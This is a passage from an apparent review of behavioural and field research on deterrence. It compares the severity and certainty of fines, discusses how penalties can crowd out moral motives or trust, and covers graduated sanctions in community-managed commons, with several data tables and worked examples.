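This person complies when the fine is $20 and violates when it is $5, although the expected fine is $4 in both cases.

People who like risk should respond more to a higher chance of a fine than to a larger fine. Friesen cites a 1995 experiment on price-fixing in which Michael Block and Vernon Gerety compared students with prisoners. The students responded more to larger fines and the prisoners more to a higher chance of detection. This fits Becker's view that offenders like risk, but Block and Gerety's questionnaire showed no difference in risk attitudes between the two groups. Whatever the reason, results from students may be a poor guide to the people who break rules most often. Friesen argues that students are a better model for regulatory offences and traffic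 violations, which ordinary people commit.

Risk aversion may not fully explain the students' choices either. Laske, in *Essays in Behavorial and Experimental Economics*, reports an experiment with Silvia Saccardo and Uri Gneezy in which participants could lie to another player for a better chance of a higher payoff. Each participant saw one of 20 versions, which varied the fine and the probability of an audit. The size of the fine affected how often people lied, but the probability of an audit did not. Laske argues that people should be nearly indifferent to risk when stakes are this small, so those who calculated carefully would respond to both. She suggests that participants used a rule of thumb based on the fine, because a sum of money is easier to grasp than a probability. If so, severe fines appear effective partly because the experimenter displays their size clearly.

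### Learning the odds from experience

Outside the laboratory, people usually aren't shown the chance of getting caught. A driver may know the fine for using a phone at the wheel, but has to judge the chance of being fined from past trips. Teodorescu, Plonsky and colleagues (2021) tested this situation in *Frequency of enforcement is more important than the severity of punishment*, using four studies in which a total of 816 students and online workers faced repeated temptations to cheat.

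In an experiment described in the American Technion Society's *On Violations, Enforcement, and Deterrence* (2021), participants could at first report false results for money without any checks. The experimenters then announced that they would check answers at random and fine people for false ones. One group faced frequent checks and small fines, while another faced rare checks and large fines with the same expected value.

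Frequent small fines reduced violations more than large fines did in all four studies. The advantage was greater among people who had cheated more in the stage without checks, who are the people an authority most needs to influence. It persisted even when the experimenters announced the size of the fine in advance, which should have made the large fines most effective as a deterrent. The advantage was greatest when inspections were very rare and disappeared at moderate inspection rates.

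Teodorescu and colleagues explain this by the way people learn. Someone deciding whether to cheat recalls a few similar occasions, and such a small sample usually doesn't include a rare event. Suppose a person gains 8 from each violation and remembers the last five. The person violates again if the remembered gains, which total 40, exceed the remembered fines. The expected fine per violation is 20 in every row of the table, so anyone who knew the true average would never violate.

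| Chance of inspection | Fine | Chance that the person violates again |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 | 90% |
| 20% | 100 | 33% |
| 40% | 50 | 8% |
| 80% | 25 | 1% |

With a 2% inspection rate, the chance of five violations without a fine is 0.98⁵, or about 90%, and the size of the fine cannot influence someone who remembers no fine. Raising the inspection rate from 2% to 20% reduces violations by 57 percentage points in this example, but raising it from 40% to 80% reduces them by only 7. This matches the finding that more frequent inspections lose their advantage once inspections are fairly common.

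Other research supports the idea that people neglect rare events they know from experience. In *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions*, Plonsky, Roth and Erev (2021) predicted that this tendency would make people reckless in a pandemic. Participants did clearly prefer the dangerous choice in the basic version of a repeated game. In *Continuous punishment and the potential of gentle rule enforcement*, Erev, Ingram and colleagues (2010) had earlier cited the same tendency as a reason for mild but regular enforcement.

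Teodorescu and colleagues explain the conflict with earlier experiments roughly by saying that severity works better when people know the odds of a fine, and certainty works better when they learn the odds from experience. But the experiments also used different inspection rates. The average rate in Friesen's rounds was 56%, and Teodorescu and colleagues would not expect certainty to have an advantage at rates like that. Anderson and Stafford included repeated play and still found a larger effect of severity, so repetition alone may not favour certainty. A cleaner test would give everyone the same task, fines and inspection rates, and tell only half of them the odds.

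For most minor rules, the experiments on learning are closer to real life, since violations are frequent, detection is rare and nobody publishes the odds. They also agree better with data on real drivers. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2020) found that a speeding ticket strongly reduced reoffending, while a higher fine added little.

### What people infer from a heavy sanction

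When an authority announces a heavy fine but doesn't say how often it checks for violations, people have to guess. They might infer that the authority cares about the offence and checks often. Or they might follow Becker's logic and suppose that it checks rarely and relies on heavy fines to save money.

Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, measured both what enforcers did and what potential offenders expected. They put 675 people into groups of three. One member could take 1,500 points that would otherwise go to the German Red Cross. An enforcer chose the chance of detection, from 25% to 85%, and higher chances cost more. The sanction was 100, 700, 1,300 or 1,900 points. Detected offenders lost the 1,500 points and paid the sanction. Potential offenders knew the size of the sanction before deciding whether to take the points, but not the chance of detection.

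A third player chose the sanction in one version, the enforcer chose it in another, and a computer drew it at random in the last. Enforcers tended to pair heavier sanctions with more detection, the opposite of Becker's recommendation, but only when a person had chosen the sanction. There is little evidence on the heaviest sanctions, because only 4 of the 151 groups that could choose a sanction of 1,900 did so.

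Offenders did not anticipate this. Friehe and colleagues asked them to guess the chance of detection at each of the four sanctions and rewarded correct guesses. Between the lowest and the highest sanction, the average guess rose by about 3 percentage points in the two versions where a person chose the sanction and fell by about 5 in the random version. These differences between versions were not statistically significant. The average changed little because about a third of offenders expected more detection with heavier sanctions and another third expected less. An authority that raises a fine therefore cannot count on people to assume that it is also watching more closely.

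The sanction itself still had a strong effect. In the version with a separate sanction-setter, the regression of Friehe and colleagues gives the following chances that an offender who expected little detection would take the money:

| Sanction | Chance of taking the money |
|---|---|
| 100 | 74% |
| 700 | 48% |
| 1,300 | 32% |
| 1,900 | 39% |

The rise at the end is well within the margin of error, and it disappears when Friehe and colleagues control for differences between participants. Most of the deterrence came from the first two increases, a pattern similar to Nagin's flattening curve. Even at a sanction of 100, about a quarter of these offenders did not take the donation, although taking it would have earned them money on average at every detection rate the enforcer could choose.

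Friehe and colleagues found that severity deterred people. Because they did not hold the expected sanction constant, they did not show that it deterred people more than an equivalent increase in certainty would have.

### Penalties scaled to the size of a business

A fine that hurts a small firm may be trivial for a large one, so an authority might fine large firms more. In *The effect of transparent unequal penalty rates on safety compliance*, Kogler, Olsen and colleagues tested whether owners of large firms would resent the higher fines and comply less. They asked 666 people in the UK to play the owner of a small or large toy business and decide, over 18 rounds, how much of the required safety costs to pay.

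Under equal rates, small and large businesses caught underpaying both paid a penalty of 50% of the amount they had evaded. Under unequal rates, small businesses still paid 50%, but large ones paid 150%. Some participants knew only their own rate, while others knew both. The table shows the average share of the required costs that participants paid.

| What participants knew | Size of business | Equal rates | Unequal rates |
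|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own rate | Small | 67% | 62% |
| Only their own rate | Large | 61% | 74% |
| Both rates | Small | 69% | 69% |
| Both rates | Large | 61% | 70% |

When large and small businesses faced unequal penalty rates, Kogler and colleagues found a gap in compliance of about 11 percentage points if participants knew only their own rate and 2 points if they knew both. They take this as a sign that telling participants both rates can make a heavy penalty backfire. But their test of whether this knowledge changed the effect of the unequal rates was not significant (p = 0.40). Most of the narrowing came from small businesses complying more, rather than large ones complying less. Large businesses complied more at 150% than at 50% whether or not they knew the other rate. At most, knowing about the unequal treatment weakened the deterrent effect of the higher penalty.

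Participants' later responses also gave little evidence of resentment. Those who knew both rates did not judge the unequal scheme significantly less fair than the equal one. People who considered the penalties fair complied slightly more, but that association does not show whether perceived fairness led to compliance or the reverse.

The experiment also allows a rough comparison between the size of a penalty and its likelihood. Tripling the penalty for large businesses raised their compliance by 10 to 13 percentage points. Doubling the chance of an audit from 10% to 20% raised compliance across all participants by 15 percentage points. Each participant saw the audit rate change from round to round but faced only one penalty rate, which may have made the audits more noticeable. Even a 20% chance of a 150% penalty costs only 30% of the evaded amount on average, so evasion was profitable on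 average in every round. Participants still paid well over half of what they owed, which suggests that many were not simply weighing the penalty against the gain.

### Whether heavier fines increased violations

In none of the experiments so far did a heavier fine clearly increase violations when the chance of detection stayed the same. In Friesen's rounds with a 20% inspection rate and a compliance cost of $5, for example, raising the fine from $10 to $20 increased compliance from 19% to 33%. *Does the Sole Description of a Tax Authority Affect Tax Evasion?* reports compliance of 82%, 84% and 85% when the fine was half the evaded tax, equal to it and twice it. The differences were not significant, but compliance varied so much within each group that the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

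However, severe fines have few ways to backfire in these experiments. Participants cannot flee an inspection, bribe an official or move on to a worse offence. Nobody loses a job over a fine of a few dollars, and an hour in a laboratory is too short for people to lose trust in an authority. The results are therefore mainly evidence of how much severity adds to deterrence, and provide almost no evidence of its long-run harm or its effect on legitimacy.

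*Do negative incentives encourage stealing?* (Hörisch and Strassmair, 2007) found, however, that weak sanctions can increase stealing. The experiment put 258 students in Mannheim into pairs. One student in each pair had 50 units and could take up to 90 from the other. A student caught stealing had to return the money and pay a fixed fine. On average, students took more under weak sanctions, such as a 60% chance of a fine of 6, than with no sanction. Only very strong sanctions, such as an 80% chance of a fine of 40, deterred them substantially.

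Hörisch and Strassmair argue that sanctions displaced the students' concern for fairness. Another possible explanation is that the fine was the same for taking 1 unit as for taking 90, so it provided no marginal deterrence. With a 60% chance of a fine of 20, taking 20 units loses 4 on average (0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 20), while taking all 90 gains 24. A student who would otherwise have taken a modest amount therefore had a reason to take either nothing or much more. Under both explanations, the problem arose when the sanction was too weak to make theft unprofitable, and a heavy enough sanction removed it.

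## Experiments on how penalties change motives and trust

Hörisch and Strassmair suspected that weak sanctions had displaced their student participants' concern for fairness, an effect economists call crowding out. A penalty gives people an outside reason to obey, but it may weaken an inner reason such as guilt, loyalty or gratitude. Violations increase if the penalty weakens the inner reason by more than it adds to the outside one.

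People may treat a fine as a price and feel entitled to break the rule as long as they pay. They may also stop wanting to cooperate if a penalty makes them feel distrusted or think that whoever imposes it is acting out of self-interest.

If people treat a fine as a price, a small fine is more likely than a large one to increase violations. Suppose a father would gain 12 from collecting his child late from day care but lose 15 through guilt, so he comes on time. If a fine of 10 removes the guilt, he is 2 better off coming late. If a fine of 20 removes the guilt, he is 8 worse off coming late, so he comes on time again. Resentment and distrust, however, could grow with the size of the penalty, and then a heavy fine might do more damage than a light one.

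### A fine for collecting children late

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 16:00, but their contracts with parents didn't mention lateness, and when parents were late, a teacher waited with the child. For four weeks the researchers only counted late pickups. Six randomly chosen centres then began charging 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected more than ten minutes late, while the other four introduced no fine. Twelve weeks later, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

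| Period | Late pickups per week, six centres with the fine | Late pickups per week, four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, fine in force | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 9–16, fine in force | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late pickups more than doubled at the centres with the fine, from roughly 5% of all pickups to 11%, and stayed high after the fine ended. Most parents still came on time on most days. The percentages are based on about 34 children per centre.

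Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had seen the teacher's patience as a favour they should not exploit, and that the fine turned it into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini need a further assumption, "once a commodity, always a commodity," to explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed.

Gneezy and Rustichini's other explanation depends on what parents learned from the fine, not on guilt. Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they were late too often, and some may have feared that the centre would exclude their child. They learned from the fine that the centre would do nothing worse than charge 10 shekels, and their fear did not return when it was removed. Gneezy and Rustichini could not tell from their data which explanation was right. If parents came later because they had learned how mild the consequences were, the experiment supports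 severity more than it counts against it.

The fine was also small compared with the price of a babysitter, 15 to 20 shekels an hour, or a parking fine, 75 shekels. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness, but they tested only one amount.

### Attempts to reproduce the price effect

In survey experiments published in 2020, online workers read a version of the day-care story and said how they would behave. A fine made them less willing to be late, and they returned to their earlier answers when the fine ended. The same happened with fines for under-reporting income. Their answers showed very little sign that fines had displaced their moral concerns. These results do not support the price effect, though people may misjudge how they would act in a real situation.

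*Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019) found the effect only in some people. Participants accepted payment for agreeing to do a task. If they broke the agreement, they kept the money but left a partner with extra work. The agreement set no charge for this, a low charge, or a charge proportional to the extra work. On average, participants did the same amount of work in all three versions, because the charges made people who cared about others' earnings less reliable and self-interested people more reliable.

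In another version, participants paid the charge to the experimenter instead of their partner, so they could no longer see it as compensation. The charge then made the people who cared about others more reliable. This is good evidence for the price mechanism, and it suggests that who receives a fine can matter as much as its size.

The wording of a penalty can also affect how people respond. In 2014, Kurz, Thomas and Fonseca told students that they would forfeit a £2 participation fee if they arrived more than 15 minutes late for an experiment. The share who came on time was 80% when the announcement presented the loss as a punishment for causing inconvenience, and 60% when it presented the loss as compensation for the cost to the project. But presenting a fine as a price does not always weaken cooperation. In a game where players contributed to a common fund, low fines had a more lasting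 effect when the experimenters presented them as a plain price change than when they presented them as a sign of what was good for the group.

Recent experiments on carbon taxes also give mixed results on crowding out. In an online trial by Pizzo, Gravert and colleagues (2024), higher taxes generally reduced demand for high-carbon goods, but a carbon tax reduced it less than an import tax did. Consumers who were concerned about the climate accounted for the whole difference. Eßer (2026), in *Behavioral effects of carbon pricing*, found that making 2,600 people in Germany more aware of the carbon price of fuel strengthened their inner motivation on average but weakened it in some subgroups. A tax carries no condemnation, so these experiments are more relevant to the price mechanism than to sanctions.

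### Penalties that suggest distrust or self-interest

People often judge a penalty by the motives of whoever imposes it. *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism* (Fehr and Rockenbach, 2003) tested this with a trust game among students in Bonn. An investor and a trustee each started with 10 units. The investor could send some of these to the trustee, the experimenters tripled the amount, and the trustee decided how much to return. The investor also stated how much they wanted back. In one version, the investor could threaten to fine the trustee 4 units for returning less than that.

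Trustees returned 41% of the tripled investment when no fine was available, 30% when the investor threatened a fine, and 48% when the investor could have threatened one but chose not to. Investors who threatened a fine ended up with 9.2 units on average, less than the 10 they started with. Those who chose not to threaten one ended up with 13.8.

The threat reduced returns mostly when investors made greedy demands. If the trustee returns two thirds of the tripled money, both players earn the same. When investors asked for no more than this, trustees returned 35% under the threat and 43% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. When investors asked for more, trustees returned 22% under the threat and 60% without it. Fehr and Rockenbach point out that punishment usually increases cooperation in games where people punish free riders for the good of the group. They conclude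 that a sanction does harm mainly when people see it as a tool for unfair gain.

The investors chose whether to threaten a fine, which weakens the comparison. Those who did also sent less money, so trustees may have seen them as less generous regardless of the threat. Among all trustees whose investors had the option of a fine, the average return was about 36%, not far below the 41% in the version without fines.

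Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2006), in *Undermining trust and cooperation*, argue that a sanctioning system can make people think others cooperate only out of self-interest. People who think this have less reason to trust the others once the sanction is gone. Mooijman (2016), in *On the determinants and consequences of punishment goals*, argues that people feel more distrusted when a leader justifies a punishment as a deterrent than when the leader says that offenders deserve it, and that feeling distrusted makes them less willing to comply. Mooijman reports four experiments that support this.

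### Punishers who profit

Police forces that keep confiscated property have a financial reason to punish. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, studied the effect of such motives in a series of games with American participants. One player received $20 and could keep it all or split it equally with a second player. A third player, the punisher, could then take $5 or $10 from the first player, whether or not that player had shared. Some punishers received a bonus for taking money.

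About 58% of players shared when there was no punisher, 59% when the punisher was unpaid, and 49% when the punisher was paid. The size of the penalty made no significant difference.

In a repeated version of the game, players shared less when punishers were paid, even though sharing still reduced their risk of punishment. Paid punishers punished 72% of selfish choices and 23% of fair splits, compared with 51% and 8% for unpaid punishers. With a $10 penalty, keeping the money instead of sharing therefore raised a player's expected loss by $4.90 when the punisher was paid and by $4.30 when the punisher was unpaid. The financial incentive to share was thus slightly stronger with paid punishers, but players shared less with them from the first round, before anyone had been punished.

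In another version of the game, Alam and Rai programmed the punisher to always punish selfish choices and never punish fair ones. Sharing increased as players gained experience over eight rounds, but the gap between paid and unpaid punishers did not close. Cooperation was restored when punishers could take money only from players who had kept everything. Part of the harm therefore seems to come from the fear of being punished for fair choices. Another part may come from a change in the perceived norm, since 72% of people who imagined a paid punisher thought the game was about maximising earnings, compared with 53% of those who imagined an unpaid one. Alam and Rai could not separate these two causes.

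People do not expect this. When Alam and Rai let 399 people in the second player's role choose the set-up they thought would earn them the most, 67% chose to have a punisher. Of these, 64% chose a paid one and 59% chose the $10 penalty. With a paid punisher and a $10 penalty, they could expect to earn $4.73, about a fifth less than the $5.84 they could expect with no punisher.

Mistaken beliefs may not fully explain such choices. Fehr and Rockenbach repeated their experiment after showing investors how trustees had responded to the fine the first time, and 34 of 50 investors still threatened to use it. This suggests that they wanted to punish cheats even at a cost to themselves.

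### Weak penalties with a norm behind them

A small penalty may still work if people take it as a sign that the behaviour is wrong. *Deviant or Wrong?* (Bicchieri, Dimant and Xiao, 2021) tested this with 418 participants at the University of Pennsylvania in a ten-round trust game. Investors could send 4 or 8 units, which the experimenters tripled, and could ask the trustee to return half. In some sessions, trustees who returned less than half after such a request lost 5 units.

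This penalty was always smaller than the cost of complying. Returning half cost the trustee 6 units after an investment of 4 and 12 units after an investment of 8, so ignoring the request saved 1 unit in the first case and 7 in the second, after the penalty. Some participants also read that most people in an earlier survey thought trustees should return at least half, while others read that most trustees in an earlier experiment had done so. The table shows the average share of the tripled money that trustees returned when investors asked for half.

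| Penalty and information | Complying cost 6 | Complying cost 12 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, no information | 29% | 37% |
| No penalty, what people thought right | 24% | 31% |
| No penalty, what most trustees did | 23% | 31% |
| Penalty, no information | 34% | 37% |
| Penalty, what people thought right | 43% | 32% |
| Penalty, what most trustees did | 32% | 22% |

Compared with the first row, only the penalty combined with information about what people thought was right significantly increased the average return, and only when complying was cheap. When complying cost 6, the penalty alone still raised the share of trustees who returned at least half from 40% to 66%, but the average hardly changed because many of them would otherwise have returned slightly less than half.

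When complying cost 12, the penalty backfired if participants had read a statement about what most trustees did. Of these participants, 52% returned nothing, compared with 26% of those given neither a penalty nor information. In a follow-up survey, most people thought that trustees should return half of a large investment but did not expect them to do so. Bicchieri and colleagues suggest that trustees decided the statement applied only to small investments, and that a penalty based on it seemed unjustified.

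In 2008, Houser and colleagues reported that a penalty alone led more trustees to return nothing when the investor asked for more than twice the penalty. Bicchieri and colleagues did not reproduce this effect, even though the request of 12 was more than twice the penalty of 5. They point out that investors in the earlier game could ask for far more than half, and such demands may have seemed greedy.

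### Comparing mild and severe penalties

Most of the penalties in these experiments were weak, so the results don't show that harsh penalties backfire. The fine in Haifa cost parents about as much as half an hour of babysitting. In Fehr and Rockenbach's game, investors who threatened a fine asked for about 14 units on average, so a trustee could save about 10 by returning nothing and paying the fine of 4. The penalty that backfired in Bicchieri and colleagues' experiment was less than half the cost of complying. When a penalty is too small to make a violation unprofitable, whether people comply depends on their inner motives. Alam and Rai did vary severity, but the drop in sharing came from the punisher's bonus.

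Researchers who varied the severity of sanctions to test its effect on moral judgement have often found the opposite of crowding out. Mulder, Verboon and de Cremer (2009), in *Sanctions and moral judgments*, report three experiments in which severe sanctions led people to disapprove more strongly of rule-breaking and of those who did it. In a game that pitted self-interest against the good of a group, for example, a moderately large fine led to stronger moral disapproval of selfish choices than a small fine did. People seem to infer from the size of a sanction how wrong the behaviour is, as the expressive account of punishment predicts.

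This inference depends on trust. In one experiment, students read about a university that punished cheating in an exam either mildly, with a rebuke, or severely, by expelling the cheater from the exam and, for a repeat offence, from their studies. The severe punishment increased moral disapproval of cheating only among students who trusted the institution. Someone who doubts an authority's judgement or motives has little reason to treat its penalties as a guide to right and wrong.

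Fair procedure also affects whether severe sanctions increase compliance. *When do severe sanctions enhance compliance?* (Verboon and van Dijke, 2011) combined a field survey with an experiment on plagiarism. Students read about mild or severe sanctions, and about rules that applied either to everyone or only to some students. Severe sanctions increased their intention to comply only when the rules applied to everyone. This fits Tyler's surveys on legitimacy and fair procedure.

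Both papers support severe sanctions when the authority is trusted or fair. When it is distrusted or unfair, the exam and plagiarism experiments suggest that severity adds nothing, but not that it backfires. The experiments recorded students' judgements and intentions, not how many later cheated. The heavier sanctions were severe but not out of proportion to the offence.

Depoorter and Vanneste found in 2005 that excessive sanctions for copying music weakened the norm that copying is wrong, and they continued this work with Van Hiel in *Copyright Backlash* (2011). The severity of the penalty itself appears to have damaged the moral reason to obey copyright law. But people who disapprove less of copying don't necessarily copy more, because they may still fear the penalty.

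*Legal Innovation and the Compliance Paradox* (Carbonara, Parisi and von Wangenheim, 2008) presents a theoretical model in which a law much harsher than people think right can increase violations. People protest against the law, approve of those who break it and try to prevent its enforcement, which strengthens the social norm that the law was meant to change. Carbonara and colleagues mention that the number of people sharing music files rose after record companies began to sue them, but they call this anecdotal, and file-sharing might well have grown without the lawsuits.

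Whether a backlash outweighs deterrence depends partly on the chance of punishment. Suppose copying music saves someone 8, and their guilt is equivalent to losing 10 as long as they consider the penalty fair. With a 0.1% chance of a 1,000 fine, the expected fine is 1. Guilt and the expected fine total 11, so they don't copy. If the fine rises to 5,000 and seems so unjust that their guilt falls to 2, the total is only 7 (5 + 2), and they start copying. If the chance of punishment were 1%, the 5,000 fine would have an expected value of 50, enough to deter them however unjust they found it. A backlash against heavy fines is therefore most likely to increase violations where detection is rare, which is also where fines should be heaviest according to Becker's argument.

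## Shared resources: case studies and experiments on graduated sanctions

Villagers who share a pasture, a forest or an irrigation canal have often watched one another closely and started with small penalties, which is the opposite of what Becker's argument recommends. Economists call these common-pool resources, meaning that it is hard to keep people out and that whatever one person takes is no longer there for the others. Each user gains by taking more than their share, but the resource may collapse if everyone does.

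### Small penalties for first offences

In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) studied communities that had long managed such resources without handing them to the state or to private owners. They included mountain villages in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation communities in Spain and the Philippines. Ostrom drew eight "design principles" from these cases, including graduated sanctions. A first offence usually brought a small penalty, and repeated or serious offences brought larger ones.

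Her account of three Japanese villages describes the full scale of sanctions. Guards patrolled the common land and could demand cash and saké from anyone they caught breaking the rules. The village kept whatever the offender had harvested, and held his tools and horse until he paid a fine. The fines ranged from very low to very high, depending on how serious the offence was and how quickly the offender made amends. As a last resort, the village could shun an offender completely or banish him.

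Ostrom thought a low first penalty made sense because people sometimes break a rule by mistake or in an emergency. A farmer who takes water out of turn to save a dying crop may resent a large fine and become less willing to follow the rules afterwards. Even a small fine shows him that the guards are doing their job, which reassures him that his neighbours are not getting away with cheating. That reassurance matters because many users will follow the rules only as long as most others do.

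De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021) note in *Taking sanctioning seriously* that Ostrom thought graduated sanctions mattered less because they punish than because they are "initially forgiving." Game theorists had supposed that a group could manage a commons by itself only if everyone threatened to stop cooperating after any violation, like the cartel members who threaten to end their agreement forever.

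### Successful and failed commons

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested the principles against 77 cases from later research. For each case, they recorded whether the community had managed its resource successfully and which principles were present. The table compares graduated sanctions with three other principles.

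| Principle | Successful cases that had it | Failed cases that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 (76%) | 7 of 19 (37%) |
| Monitors check on users and the resource | 32 of 35 (91%) | 10 of 28 (36%) |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 (93%) | 1 of 9 (11%) |
| Most users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 (77%) | 7 of 23 (30%) |

Graduated sanctions were about twice as common in successful cases as in failures, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.019). Monitors who answered to the users were much more strongly linked with success, although that comparison includes only nine failures. This is consistent with Nagin's view that certainty matters more than severity.

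The comparison for graduated sanctions includes few cases because Cox and colleagues excluded any case whose description lacked clear information about the principle. This removed more than half of the 77 cases. The remaining cases may be unusual, since researchers are more likely to describe a scale of penalties that seemed important.

A community without graduated sanctions may have had no working sanctions at all, so the table does not compare mild penalties with harsh ones. Cox and colleagues describe three communities in Maharashtra, India, that all had graduated penalties on paper, but only the one that enforced them strictly managed its forest well.

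We can't tell from long-lived commons alone whether graduated sanctions helped them last, because commons that collapsed may have used such sanctions just as often. Cox and colleagues avoid this problem by including failures, but a correlation between graduated sanctions and success could still have other causes. A village with little cheating can be lenient without much risk, so mild penalties may be a result of cooperation rather than its cause. Being close-knit may also lead villages both to preserve their forests and to prefer mild penalties. In one district of Zimbabwe, people preferred negotiating a consensus to imposing sanctions, and the village that managed its water best also cooperated unusually well in other matters.

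Poor conditions can also lead to more enforcement, which can make enforcement look harmful. A study of 95 community forests in India found that forests with guards were in worse condition than those without. The study's explanation was that villagers hired guards and imposed fines more often when their forest was already in trouble.

De Moor and colleagues coded the written rules of 24 Dutch, English and Spanish commons, all of which lasted at least 180 years and some more than 600. Commoners who could govern themselves used fewer sanctions, and used them mainly to protect their most vulnerable resources. Graduated sanctions were less important than Ostrom had suggested, and commoners reserved them mostly for immediate threats to the resource. Some commons also varied the penalty for the same offence according to the circumstances or the offender's status.

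Because all 24 commons lasted a long time, they cannot show what makes a commons last, only that a feature is unnecessary if some survived without it. But the archives do not record informal sanctions, and a neighbour's rebuke may often have served as the first step of the scale.

### Why differences between people matter

A flat penalty treats a careless person and a habitual cheat alike. In *Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous*, Iwasa and Lee (2013) use a mathematical model to argue that graduated punishment is efficient when people differ.

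Suppose 100 herders share a pasture, and guards detect half of all violations. Ten are opportunists, who gain 40 from each violation and break the rule whenever they expect to profit. The other 90 are careful, but over ten years the guards catch each of them once for an accidental violation. The village can fine herders 100 for every offence, or 10 for the first and 100 for each later one.

| | Flat penalty of 100 | 10 first, then 100 |
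|---|---|---|
| Deliberate violations by the 10 opportunists | 0 | 20 on average |
| Total penalties on the 90 careful herders | 9,000 | 900 |

The flat penalty deters opportunists from the start, because its expected value of 50 exceeds their gain. Under the graduated scale, an opportunist keeps violating until the guards first catch him, which takes two violations on average. After that he faces the full penalty and stops. The village therefore accepts 20 more violations to spare careful herders 8,100 in penalties. If the penalties are a pure loss, this is worthwhile as long as each violation does less than 405 of harm (8,100/20). If they are fines that the village can spend, the benefit is smaller and is mainly less resentment and less risk for honest people.

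If all 100 herders were opportunists, the graduated scale would add 200 violations, and there would be no careful herders to spare. It would also work badly if detection were rare. With a 5% chance of detection, each opportunist would commit 20 violations on average before his first penalty, and the later penalty would have to exceed 800 to stop him. A low first penalty therefore works best where guards are effective, as they were in most of the successful cases that Cox and colleagues reviewed. The villagers must also be able to remember who has offended before.

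Simulations favour graduated punishment in some settings and strict punishment in others. *Strict or Graduated Punishment?* (Shimao and Nakamaru, 2013) simulated populations whose members contribute to a common fund and can punish those who contribute less. Graduated punishment rose gradually with the shortfall, while strict punishment jumped to its full size. When players met at random, cooperation reached 82% of the maximum under graduated punishment and 49% under strict punishment. When players interacted only with their neighbours on a grid, it reached 71% under graduated punishment and 99% under strict punishment. Since villagers also deal mostly with the same neighbours, the grid result counts against the view that graduated punishment is generally superior. However, the simulated penalties depended on the size of the violation, not on the offender's record.

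van Klingeren and Buskens (2024), in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, compared the two kinds of sanction directly in a laboratory. Participants shared a resource and could sanction each other, with either strict sanctions or graduated ones that depended on the offender's record. Graduated sanctions were more effective at sustaining cooperation in the long term.

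The herder example cannot explain this result, because its graduated scale spares careful people but never reduces violations. Graduated sanctions can increase cooperation only if strict ones somehow reduce it. This could happen as Ostrom suggests, if people who receive a heavy penalty for an honest mistake stop cooperating.

### Stronger punishment when records contain errors

Ambrus and Greiner (2012), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, tested what happens when a group sometimes mistakes cooperation for cheating. They put 339 students in Sydney into groups of three for 50 rounds. In each round, every member received 20 tokens and either kept them or put them all into a common fund. The fund paid each member 10 tokens for every contribution, so a member gained 10 by withholding, while the group as a whole lost 10.

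In half of the groups, members saw accurately who had contributed. In the others, each contribution had a 10% chance of appearing as "no contribution," and everyone knew this. Groups had either no punishment, regular punishment, or strong punishment. Under regular punishment, each token spent took 3 tokens from another member, up to what that member had earned in the round. Under strong punishment, each token took 6, without this limit.

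Contributions increased with the strength of punishment whether or not the records were accurate, but net earnings did not. In the table, average earnings before punishment are calculated from contributions. The amount lost is those earnings minus net earnings, and it includes what the punishers spent. All figures are in tokens per person per round.

| Records | Punishment | Contribution | Earnings before punishment | Lost to punishment | Net earnings |
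|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | None | 5.59 | 22.80 | 0 | 22.80 |
| Accurate | Regular | 12.40 | 26.20 | 2.54 | 23.66 |
| Accurate | Strong | 17.61 | 28.81 | 3.36 | 25.45 |
| 10% error | None | 4.04 | 22.02 | 0 | 22.02 |
| 10% error | Regular | 9.60 | 24.80 | 5.70 | 19.10 |
| 10% error | Strong | 16.04 | 28.02 | 4.54 | 23.48 |

With accurate records, each increase in the strength of punishment added more through cooperation than it cost. When the records contained errors, earnings fell under regular punishment compared with no punishment, then rose under strong punishment. Regular punishment added 2.78 tokens through higher contributions but cost 5.70. Moving from regular to strong punishment added another 3.22 tokens through cooperation and reduced the loss from punishment by 1.16.

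Errors in the records lead members to spend more on punishment because people who contributed sometimes appear not to have. Even if all three members contribute, there is a 27% chance in each round that the records show at least one of them as not contributing (1 − 0.9³). Under regular punishment, members spent more than twice as much on punishing each other when the records contained errors as when they were accurate. Members who were punished after contributing became less likely to contribute in the next round, as Ostrom's explanation would predict.

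Regular punishment was also too weak to make withholding unprofitable. A member recorded as withholding lost at most 6.7 tokens on average, less than the 10 tokens gained by withholding. Under strong punishment, the average loss was about 10 tokens, so more members contributed and there was less reason to punish. Each punishment took away more tokens, but members punished each other so much less often that the total taken was slightly lower than under regular punishment.

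This result supports severity in one respect, since a penalty too weak to deter can be the worst choice once a group has decided to punish, as Bentham warned. But when the records had a 10% error rate, strong punishment raised members' earnings by only 1.46 tokens compared with no punishment, a difference that could be due to chance. With accurate records it raised them by 2.65 tokens, so the errors removed almost half of the benefit.

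The evidence is firmer for the rising side of the U than for the falling side. Each combination in the table includes only 18 to 20 groups. In a direct comparison of group averages with faulty records, strong punishment led to higher earnings than regular punishment (p = 0.033), but the difference between regular punishment and none was not significant (p = 0.32). Ambrus and Greiner did find a significant loss from regular punishment in a regression that used all the treatments together.

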